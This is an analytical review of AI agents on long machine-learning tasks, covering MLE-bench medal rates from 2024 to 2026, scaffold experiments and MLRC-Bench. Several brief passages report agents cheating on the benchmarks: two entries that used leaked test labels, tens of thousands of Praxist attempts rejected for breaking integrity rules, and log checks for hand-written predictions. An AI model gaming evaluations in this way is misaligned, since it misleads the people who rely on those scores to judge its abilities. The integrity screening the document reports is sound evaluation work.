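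In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, adds a parameter κ:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

With κ = 1 this is the half-life model. With κ below 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on. Fits to METR's data gave κ values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as *h*, the success rate would be 0.1% with κ = 1, about 6% with κ = 0.6, and about 20% with κ = 0.37.

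But the curve doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose that an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.1, and that half of all tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The half-life model would predict 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but it appears to fall after the first hour because the longer tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

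### Agents can repair some errors

Multiplying probabilities also makes little sense if an agent can fix its mistakes. An AIDE run, for example, needs only one good program, so extra steps raise its chance of success. In the sample by Ko and colleagues, 31% of programs ran cleanly. If each new program independently had that chance of running, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of ten would run.

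*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors while using websites and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%.

Repairs on this scale would raise the expected success rate on a long chain, but it would still be low. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs 52% of them, its success rate on 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 9%. It would have to repair 90% of its errors to reach 61%. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a model in which an error puts a run into a damaged state, and the run then either recovers or fails for good. With their illustrative numbers, raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 25% per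 step increases survival over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

Duan and colleagues also found some support for the view that every error counts. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired all their errors, 18.0% when they had repaired only some, and 20.6% when they had repaired none. But harder tasks may produce both more unrepaired errors and more failures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the repairs caused the successes.

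Other studies found much less repair:

- In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages. After a failed stage, they did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of cases.
- In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-using agents took over work that they had already damaged. The best result was GPT-5.5's pass@3 of 25.5%. Recognising the error helped only a little: 15.6% of runs that did so passed, against 12.2% of the others.
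- Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since they looked only at failures, these figures don't show how often agents repair errors in general.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Typing into the wrong box on a web page has a visible effect within a step or two, while a wrong assumption built into a program may have none until a hidden test fails. Competition tasks involve both types. A crash produces an error message, but a badly chosen validation set produces a plausible score.

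### What data would settle the question

A near-zero solve rate could come from many small, independent slips or from one obstacle that the agent can't get past. The two look the same on the full task because nearly every run fails either way. Shorter versions of the task would distinguish them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, cutting the task from 500 steps to 250 raises the solve rate from 0.7% to 8%, and cutting it to 125 raises the rate to 28%. If one step is impossible, the rate stays at zero in every version that includes that step, and runs keep failing at the same point.

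Repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both chances are 41%. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, the risk rises during a task, and if they succeed less often, it falls.

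Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk in the main analyses. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk for the five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the newer release, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Zhao notes that an apparent rise could mean either that errors accumulate or that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human working time. Distinguishing these explanations would take repeated runs of the same task at several lengths. Inserting errors into some of the runs, as Sinha and colleagues did, would also measure how well agents recover.

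InnoGym has no data on how results vary with task length, since it set each task at only one length. Its results slightly favour fixed obstacles as the explanation for failures, because an agent's three runs at a task usually all succeeded or all failed.

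## How scores on the same Kaggle tasks rose from 2024 to 2026

InnoGym tested its agents once, in 2025, so we can't tell from its results whether later agents would have managed the two tasks with no valid submission. But researchers have been running new agents on MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions since October 2024, when the best agent won medals in about 17% of its runs. By November 2026, several agents had passed 70%.

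### How MLE-bench works

Chan and colleagues, who built the benchmark at OpenAI, started with 5,673 Kaggle contests and removed those organised by users, which had been vetted less strictly. That left 586. They then dropped contests with little relevance to modern work and contests whose scoring or test set they couldn't reproduce. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each of the 75 that remained. Another seven contests form a practice set, so that developers don't have to tune their agents on the 75.

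Chan and colleagues' estimates of an engineer's working time divide the 75 into three tiers:

| Tier | Engineer's time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | over 10 hours | 15 |

One pass through all 75 competitions, at 24 hours each, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor. Many researchers therefore run only the low tier, which they call MLE-bench Lite. The main score is the share of runs that win a medal of any colour. The benchmark's guidelines recommend at least three runs per competition.

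### Who gets a medal

An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the contest's private leaderboard. The full set of cutoffs is:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entrants |
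| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entrants |

A medal requires a higher relative rank in a large contest. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the number of teams for several of the competitions. A contest on detecting insults in online comments had 50 teams, so 20th place was enough for bronze and 5th for gold. A contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images had 3,330 teams, so 333rd place was enough for bronze, but only the top 16 teams, or 0.5% of the field, earned gold.

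An entry's rank can also differ a lot from its quality. In one contest, entrants predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The gold cutoff was only a tenth of the way from an uninformed guess to a perfect score, presumably because people's preferences are hard to predict. In a May 2022 contest on artificial tabular data, the gold cutoff was 99.6% of the way. Ko and colleagues describe an extreme case, a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 in that contest beats almost 88% of entrants but earns no medal.

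Medal counts also don't show progress below the medal cutoff. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) found that small models win medals on only one or two competitions, always the same ones, so their medal count stays flat even when they improve on the others. No submission won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions that Ko and colleagues used.

### From 17% to 61% in sixteen months

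In October 2024, the weakest agent, MLAB running on GPT-4o, won no medals in the medium or high tier. It ran three times on each of the 53 competitions in those tiers and failed all 159 times. By the formula for repeated failures, its average medal rate there was probably below 2%.

The table shows results for some of the leading agents since then, taken from MLE-bench's public leaderboard. *ScienceFlow* contains the most recent collection of these results. The last four columns give the percentage of runs that won a medal.

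| Date | Agent | Backbone | Hours per run | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 48.4 |
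| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |

Scores rose first in the low tier. In the medium tier, they stayed near 20% until September 2025 and then nearly tripled in five months. By February 2026, several agents had reached about 60% overall and 40% in the high tier.

The tiers poorly predicted which tasks were hard for the agents of 2024. With either backbone model, AIDE won medals more often in the high tier than in the medium tier, even though the high-tier tasks would take an engineer longer. By the end of 2025, the leading agents did worse in each higher tier.

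The table leaves out two entries from February 2026 whose developers declared that their agents had used leaked test labels. One, Disarray, combined several backbones and won medals in 77.8% of all runs and 71.1% of runs in the high tier.

### The results of August to November 2026

The table below shows four of the agents with more recent results on all 75 competitions. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested two of these agents, their own Praxist and Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) published the newest result in November, in *Pro² Agent*.

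| Date | Agent | Main backbone | Results counted per task | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | three runs | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Aug 2026 | Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | best accepted attempt | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, 24 hours | Gemini 3.5 Flash | one run | – | – | – | 70.7 |
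| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, 48 hours | Gemini 3.5 Flash | one run | – | – | – | 76.0 |

Praxist's 80% isn't directly comparable with the other scores because, for each task, Li and colleagues took the attempt with the best official score among those that passed their check for cheating. In an ordinary run, the agent must choose its final submission without seeing official scores, so Praxist's result is closer to a pass@k than to a single-run success rate.

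The Claude Code result may be more informative, because Claude Code has no scaffold designed for Kaggle. It won medals on 55 of the 75 tasks, counting five tasks without an accepted score as failures. Its model fees were about $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist. Both agents had powerful H100 processors, could run up to eight experiments at once on each task, and had 36 hours instead of 24 on five tasks.

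The ScienceFlow result has the best statistical support because it comes from three complete runs, which won 54, 53 and 51 medals. Since those runs differed by as many as three medals, luck could explain much of the difference between Pro² Agent's 53 medals in its 24-hour run and 57 in its 48-hour run. Chen and colleagues also list 70.7% for AIBuildAI-2, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, and about 65% in 12 hours for two others, Iris and a version of MLEvolve running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 70% in 24 hours is a reasonable summary of what purpose-built agents achieved in the second half of 2026.

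Making a valid submission, the lowest pass mark, no longer separates the leading agents. In 2024 the best agent made valid submissions in 82.8% of runs, whereas Pro² Agent made them on all 75 tasks. The rate has not risen steadily, however. In 2025 R&D-Agent with GPT-5 made valid submissions in only 53.3% of runs, yet it won more medals than ML-Master, which made them in 93.3%. About two thirds of R&D-Agent's valid submissions earned a medal, compared with just under a third of ML-Master's.

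General-purpose coding agents have also caught up on the low tier. In 2024, the general scaffolds MLAB and OpenHands, both running GPT-4o, won medals there in 4.5% and 12.1% of runs, respectively. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) reports medal rates of 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and 77.3% for GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, with 12 hours per run. One task is worth 4.5 points on this tier, so small differences between these agents mean little.

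Du and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, for this kind of work. Before training, it won medals in 37.9% of low-tier runs, about the same rate as o1-preview in 2024. The rate rose to 47.0% after training on examples of general coding and tool use, to 62.1% after training on recorded attempts at machine-learning and scientific tasks, and to 72.7% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model according to the results of its own experiments. In Claude Code, a scaffold that Du and colleagues had not designed for it, the trained model still reached 69.7%, compared with 42.4% for the original.

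### What made the difference

On the 53 medium and high-tier competitions where MLAB won no medals in 2024, ScienceFlow won medals in 66% of its runs and Claude Code won medals on 70% of the tasks. The medal cutoffs had not changed, so MLAB scored zero because of the limits of MLAB and GPT-4o, not because the competitions were out of reach for language-model agents.

The record is much less useful for explaining why scores rose, since backbones, scaffolds and hardware all changed together. A few pairs of leaderboard entries differ in only one of the named parts:

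| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, with o1-preview: AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Scaffold, with Gemini 2.5 Pro: Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% | 59.6% |
| Backbone, in Famou-Agent 2.0: Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% | 64.4% |

Famou-Agent gained more from its new scaffold than from its new backbone. But these are separate entries, not controlled experiments, so its developers may have changed other things too. Developers can also see which of the 75 tasks their agents fail and adjust the scaffold until those tasks work, in which case some of the gain might not carry over to new competitions. The practice set exists to prevent this, but the leaderboard doesn't show which developers tuned only on it.

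**Hardware** also improved. Chan and colleagues gave each run one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory, while Pro² Agent had an A100 and ScienceFlow had up to two GPUs. *ScienceFlow* estimates that the agent's medal rate would have been 63.6% instead of 70.2% with only one GPU. Extra hardware helps only if the agent uses it, and when Chan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to.

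**Newer pretrained neural networks** give agents an advantage over the original entrants. Du and colleagues describe a run on a 2013 contest to recognise birds from sound recordings. Their model raised its score from 0.58 to 0.964, above the gold cutoff of 0.935, largely by adapting networks already trained on audio. The human entrants of 2013 had no such networks. This helps to explain why agents win medals in old contests, but it explains less of the rise since 2024, because the agents of 2024 could have used many of the same networks.

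**Experience with other competitions** is another possible cause. In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that, after each competition, writes short notes on what worked and what failed. Without notes, the agent won medals in nine of the 22 low-tier competitions. They then reran the 13 failures with general notes from earlier competitions, and the agent won medals in eight of them, raising the total to 17 (77.3%). Because they reran only the failures, the total could not fall, and the agent might have won some of those eight medals on a second attempt without notes.

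A smaller comparison by Kim and colleagues avoids that problem. On eight competitions, the agent won five medals with no notes, five with all 159 notes loaded at once, and eight with only the notes relevant to its task. With so few competitions and a difference of three medals, the result is only suggestive.

### Did the agents remember the solutions?

Winners of Kaggle contests often publish their methods, so a language model may have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions, which made no difference to GPT-4o's results. They also tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it was more familiar with. To measure familiarity, they calculated the average probability the model assigned to each successive token in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data.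 Familiarity did not correlate with GPT-4o's scores.

Chan and colleagues also checked for direct copying by using a program to compare the code behind every medal-winning submission with 50 leading public notebooks from the same competition. They used GPT-4o to search the logs for forbidden shortcuts, such as writing predictions by hand instead of training a model. They inspected the flagged cases themselves and found no plagiarism or rule-breaking.

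These tests are good evidence about GPT-4o in 2024, but Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset of *Titanic* passengers. The competitions date from 2012 to 2024, so a backbone model from 2026 may have been trained on the winners' accounts of all of them.

The MLExpert experiment provides some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues removed competitions that overlapped with MLE-bench from the extra training data. The model had therefore already read anything it knew about the 22 test competitions when it scored 37.9%, before the extra training. That training may have taught it to use what it remembered better, but it also raised the model's results on other kinds of task, such as improving algorithms.

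Cheating became a larger practical problem in the meantime. Li and colleagues rejected 85,960 of Praxist's attempts for breaking their integrity rules. On nine tasks, they had to discard the best attempt and everything derived from the same line of work, but the replacements still won medals on seven of them. The screening removed at most two of Praxist's medals, so its high score doesn't depend mainly on the attempts that Li and colleagues caught.

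### Competitions that still yield no medal

ScienceFlow's results include a list by task. In three runs each, 21 of the 75 competitions produced no medal:

| Tier | Without a medal | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 22 (18%) | taxi fares; dog breeds; catheters on chest X-rays; artificial tabular data |
| Medium | 9 of 38 (24%) | order of cells in code notebooks; forces between atoms in molecules; keywords for web questions; neutrino directions; toxic comments; question answering; salt in seismic images; organs in abdominal scans; ventilator pressure |
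| High | 8 of 15 (53%) | molecules drawn as diagrams; aircraft contrails; harmful brain activity; neck fractures; breast cancer; COVID-19 on chest X-rays; smartphone positions; ink in ancient scrolls |

The clearest pattern among these competitions is that they require a lot of work from people. More than half of the high-tier tasks are on the list, compared with about a fifth of the others. Subject matter explains less, since medical, physics, language and tabular tasks all appear often.

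The form of the answer may matter too. Li and colleagues group 26 of the 75 tasks as image classification, where a program mostly has to label pictures. Five of those (19%) are on the list, compared with 16 of the other 49 (33%). Many of these require a more complex answer, such as the outline of an organ or the correct order of a notebook's cells. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

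A system can also come close to a medal without winning one. On the artificial tabular data, ScienceFlow averaged 0.988, where guessing scores 0.5, but the gold cutoff is 0.998 and the top leaderboard scores are very close together.

Other agents have won medals on at least 11 of the 21. Claude Code won them on notebook order, neutrino directions and breast cancer, and Pro² Agent won one on molecular diagrams. Praxist won none on those four, but its totals in each tier imply medals on at least seven others. Together, these four agents had therefore won medals on at least 65 of the 75 competitions by November 2026. This count is generous because it combines the best results of several agents.

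Two high-tier tasks show how much the remaining obstacles differ. In the molecular task, a program has to turn a drawing of a molecule into a standard line of text. The score is the average number of single-character changes needed to correct the answer, so lower is better. Praxist scored about 25, Claude Code about 24, ScienceFlow 4.8, and Pro² Agent 1.9, which earned bronze. Chen and colleagues found that two other families of agents won no medal on this task in earlier runs.

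Pro² Agent records a hypothesis about what is limiting its score and then tests one change at a time. On this task, it found that shrinking the drawings to a standard size had erased details of the chemical bonds, and that small errors early in the text spoiled the rest. Cropping the empty margins and using larger images reduced its validation error from above 15 to 4.6. It then excluded answers that broke the rules of chemistry, the error fell to 1.7, and the two changes together were enough for a medal.

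The breast-cancer task seems to depend more on computing power. The signs of disease can occupy less than a thousandth of a mammogram, and fewer than 2% of cases are positive. Pro² Agent identified both problems, and using larger images raised its validation score from 0.26 to 0.35. A bigger model then trained unstably and scored only 0.04. A version meant to fix this exceeded the agent's four-hour limit per experiment. The agent recorded the task as limited by resources and won no medal.

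Claude Code scored 0.47 on the same task and won a medal, with considerably more hardware. Praxist had access to the same processors as Claude Code but scored only 0.28, so computing power alone was not enough.

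## Experiments that change the scaffold, the model, the time or the starting code

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a study from EPFL and Apple, separated some of the possible causes of the rising MLE-bench scores. It changed the scaffold while keeping the hardware, time budget and underlying model fixed. Letting the model open files and run programs directly helped most. Further additions, such as search rules and teams of agents, helped little or made results worse.

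### How the scaffold study worked

The study, dated October 2026, uses 30 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions: five from the low tier, 21 from the medium tier and four from the high tier. Every run had one A100 GPU, and most runs used the language model GLM 5.2. The first experiments used 29 of the 30 tasks. The comparison with other published scaffolds used all 30, after four of them were repaired.

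The study reports both medal rates and the agent's percentile on the human leaderboard. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals, which Brilliantov and colleagues calculated by resampling the runs within each task. The intervals therefore reflect random variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

### Direct access to files and programs

In the simplest condition, the backbone model works through a chat. It receives the task description and an overview of the data and must reply with a complete program. The scaffold runs the program and, if the program fails, returns the error message with a request for a corrected version.

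The alternative is a coding agent, in which the backbone model can look through the data, write and run small programs, and investigate errors before it starts one full training run. In both conditions, the agent had up to six hours to produce one submission.

GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest backbones, did far better when run as coding agents. Even Gemma 4, a much smaller model, improved. Brilliantov and colleagues call this by far the largest effect they measured, but they show it only in a chart and give no numbers.

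The gain depended on the backbone. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both conditions, while the final versions did clearly better with direct access. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the final versions had received more training in long sessions of tool use, but their experiments don't test this.

### Search rules and one long session

The next experiments allowed 24 hours per run. In four of the conditions, the agent worked in separate coding sessions of up to six hours, and a fixed rule decided which earlier solution each new session should build on:

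- **Chain** always uses the latest solution.
- **Greedy** uses the solution with the best validation score.
- **UCB1** balances a solution's rank against how often earlier sessions have already built on it.
- **Best-of-N** starts every session from nothing and submits the solution with the best validation score.

In a fifth condition, called Malena, the agent works in one uninterrupted session with no search rule, so it decides what to try. It may register any number of submissions. If it stops early, the scaffold sends it the remaining time and a prompt to continue.

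| Method | Percentile of the submission the agent chose | Percentile of its best submission | Malena's lead in medal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 (66.7 to 71.8) | 71.2 | – |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.4) | 70.9 | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.4 to 68.7) | 69.0 | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0 to 67.4) | 66.9 | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 (61.2 to 67.1) | 71.0 | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |

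No search rule reliably beat another. The largest percentile difference, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.7 points (−1.4 to 6.6). Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs (54.8 to 63.9), more than any search rule, although two of the four intervals for its lead only just exclude zero.

Malena's lead over Best-of-N comes mostly from choosing better among its solutions. The best submissions from the two methods were almost equally good, but Best-of-N often chose a worse one. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this happens because each independent session sets aside its own validation data, so scores from different sessions aren't comparable. When they gave all sessions a common starting point with one validation method, the loss from poor choices fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the best solutions also got worse, and the agent's final submissions did not improve.

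### Teams, reminders and memory

For the experiments with several agents, Brilliantov and colleagues chose 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty. They removed the tasks that Gemma 4 could solve and those that Kimi K3 could not.

| Set-up | Medal rate | Difference from one agent, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (Malena) | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) | – |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to helpers | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) | −10.5 (−22.0 to 1.0) |
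| Three independent agents | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) | −3.3 (−14.9 to 8.2) |
| Three agents that can message one another | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) | −22.4 (−33.7 to −10.8) |

The messaging set-up did clearly worse than the single agent, and no other set-up differed clearly from it. The three agents shared one machine, so the experiment doesn't show what a team could do with three times the hardware.

Small changes also affected the medal rate. Automatic time reminders, sent after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the session, lowered it by 10.6 points (3.7 to 17.9) on the 29 tasks, possibly because they distracted the agent. Removing both the tool that reports the remaining time and the tools for running jobs in the background lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9).

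Another experiment tested forgetting, a common explanation for failures on long tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's context window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten tasks. The software then had to summarise the session an average of 9.5 times per run, discarding about three quarters of the text each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% (42.2 to 71.5) to 50.0% (35.2 to 64.8), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

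### Published scaffolds with the same backbone

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds under the same conditions as Malena. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs, each of which the backbone model writes in a single reply. Arbor, AiScientist and ScienceFlow organise longer sessions in which the model uses tools. The table shows the share of 24-hour runs that won a medal.

| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
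|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (55.6 to 64.4) | 60.0 (56.7 to 63.3) | 52.2 (46.7 to 57.8) | 50.0 (46.7 to 54.4) | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 (58.3 to 66.7) | 45.8 (41.7 to 50.0) | 47.1 (42.3 to 52.2) | 39.2 (35.0 to 42.5) | 24.4 (18.9 to 30.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 (37.8 to 51.1) | 50.0 (45.6 to 54.4) | 45.6 (40.0 to 51.1) | 26.7 (21.1 to 32.2) | 34.4 (28.9 to 40.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 (14.4 to 21.1) | – | 20.0 (15.6 to 24.4) | 22.2 (17.8 to 26.7) | – |

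No published scaffold clearly beat Malena with the three stronger backbones. With Gemma 4, MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points (6.4 to 14.7), but its 4.4-point lead in medal rate could be due to chance (−1.1 to 10.0). So a weaker backbone may still benefit from a scaffold that organises the work for it.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that the backbone is the main cause of good performance. Their table supports a narrower claim, that elaborate scaffolds do no better than a simple one when the backbone is strong. The choice of scaffold still made a large difference. Medal rates ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% across scaffolds using the GLM 5.2 backbone, compared with 17.8% to 62.5% across backbones using the Malena scaffold.

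The comparison between Malena and the other scaffolds is also less reliable than the experiments within Malena's code. ScienceFlow won medals in 34.4% of runs on these 30 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its developers had reported 70.2% on all 75 tasks with a model of that name. The mix of tiers doesn't explain the gap, because the rates its developers reported for each tier would give about 72% on these 30 tasks. The extra graphics processor its developers used explains only a few points. The rest may come from the particular tasks or from the way Brilliantov and colleagues configured ScienceFlow.

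The researchers did try to treat the other scaffolds fairly, and their records show how easily a setting can produce a zero. MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash won no medals on a set of ten tasks when the model reasoned at maximum effort. At medium effort, with the same tasks and 24 hours, it won medals in 25% of runs (10 to 30). At maximum effort, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning in each reply, which left time for only 18.5 programs per run instead of 62.8. A software incompatibility also made every request of one type from MLEvolve to GLM 5.2 fail until the researchers fixed it.

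The ten tasks that were hardest across the scaffolds remained difficult with every scaffold, and Malena kept only a small lead on them. At least seven of the ten are also among the 21 competitions for which ScienceFlow reports no medal.

Malena is simple, but it sends the whole history of its session to the backbone model at every turn, so a typical run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model fees, compared with $2 for AiScientist. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost more than either, between $24 and $85.

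### What the study implies for older results

The benefit of direct access seems to be recent. In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on MLE-bench. AIDE, which doesn't give the backbone direct access, won medals in 8.7% of runs. OpenHands and MLAB, which do, won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. All three made valid submissions at similar rates, between 44% and 55%. AIDE was the only one designed for Kaggle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct access. Still, direct access alone was not enough for GPT-4o to match the medal rate it reached with AIDE.

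The 2025 InnoGym results are mixed on whether direct access helps. MLAB and CodeAct gave DeepSeek-v3.1 direct access, and AIDE did not. MLAB made the most valid submissions, but CodeAct made no more than AIDE. A 2026 scaffold might therefore not have made these runs succeed with the same model. Similarly, the preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained little from direct access.

Results from the scaffolds and backbones of 2025 are poor evidence of what a 2026 backbone trained to work as a coding agent can do on the same tasks.

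### More attempts and more time

Chan and colleagues also tested whether giving agents more attempts or more time improved their results. With eight attempts per competition instead of one, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions, up from 16.9%.

Allowing eight attempts doubled the success rate, but the gain would have been much larger if every attempt at every competition had had the same independent 16.9% chance of a medal. In that case, eight attempts would have produced at least one medal on about 77% of competitions. Instead, the successes were concentrated on certain tasks, and about two thirds of the competitions would still yield no medal in eight attempts.

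Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 helped less than giving it six separate 24-hour attempts. With the AIDE scaffold, its medal rate rose from 8.7% in 24 hours to 11.8% in 100 hours, even though Chan and colleagues also raised the limit on the number of programs from 500 to 5,000. It won many of its medals in the first few hours. With six attempts, it won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions.

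That comparison favours separate attempts, partly because a competition counts as solved if any of the six attempts wins a medal, whereas the agent in the 100-hour run has to choose one final submission without seeing its test score. The number of medals sometimes fell during the long runs because AIDE had replaced a winning program with a worse one.

Hardware made little difference to GPT-4o either. Without any graphics processor, it won medals in 9.1% of runs, about the same as with one.

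The 2026 study found a similar pattern with GLM 5.2, a much stronger model. The table combines the study's results for this model on the same 29 tasks.

| Time budget | Method | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 hours | One coding session | 55.2 (54.3 to 56.0) |
| 12 hours | Best-of-N | 62.6 (60.3 to 64.6) |
| 24 hours | Best-of-N | 64.2 (61.2 to 67.1) |
| 24 hours | Malena | 69.3 (66.7 to 71.8) |

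Doubling the time for Best-of-N from 12 to 24 hours added 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Using the same 24 hours for one continuous session added another 5.1 points (1.3 to 9.0). In Malena and the published scaffolds, the best score so far rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten hours. Later gains came mostly in occasional jumps.

Brilliantov and colleagues also varied the time budget of Malena running on a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Malena's best submissions improved steadily as the budget grew. Agents with different budgets had different scores at the same point in a run, so they apparently planned for the time they had. Stopping a 24-hour run after 12 hours is therefore not the same as giving an agent a 12-hour budget.

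These results make InnoGym's 12-hour limit a less likely explanation for its missing submissions. They don't rule it out, because Kaggle tasks may need less computing time than InnoGym's tasks.

### MLRC-Bench: the same competitions with working code

Both InnoGym competitions without a valid submission also appear in *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), which gives agents a working solution to start from. The benchmark contains seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences and workshops. For each one, the agent receives a simple baseline method, a prepared software environment, and programs that evaluate a method with a single command. The agent may edit only the folder containing the methods.

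The score shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human result the agent has closed:

score = (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline) × 100.

An agent scores 0 if it matches the baseline, 100 if it matches the best human, and below 0 if it does worse than the baseline. All the agents used the MLAB scaffold, with up to five hours and 50 steps per run, or ten hours and 100 steps for rainfall prediction. The table shows the best of eight runs for each backbone.

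| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Action Localisation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cross-Domain Meta-Learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Next-product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Merging language models | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Making a model forget data | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | −94.7 | −18.0 |
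| Finding hidden triggers in a model | 12.9 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 39.9 | 10.4 |
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 47.5 |
| **Average** | **9.3** | **6.3** | **4.2** | **−5.2** | **5.4** |

The best agent, Gemini, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Rainfall prediction accounts for about two thirds of that figure, and without it Gemini's average would be 3.7%. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues think agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. Claude's average was negative because of one task, making a model forget data. Without its failure there, it would have averaged 9.7%.

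On the two competitions where every InnoGym run failed, each of the five backbones produced at least one valid submission. However, the best agent closed only 0.8% of the gap on action localisation, and no agent matched the baseline on meta-learning.

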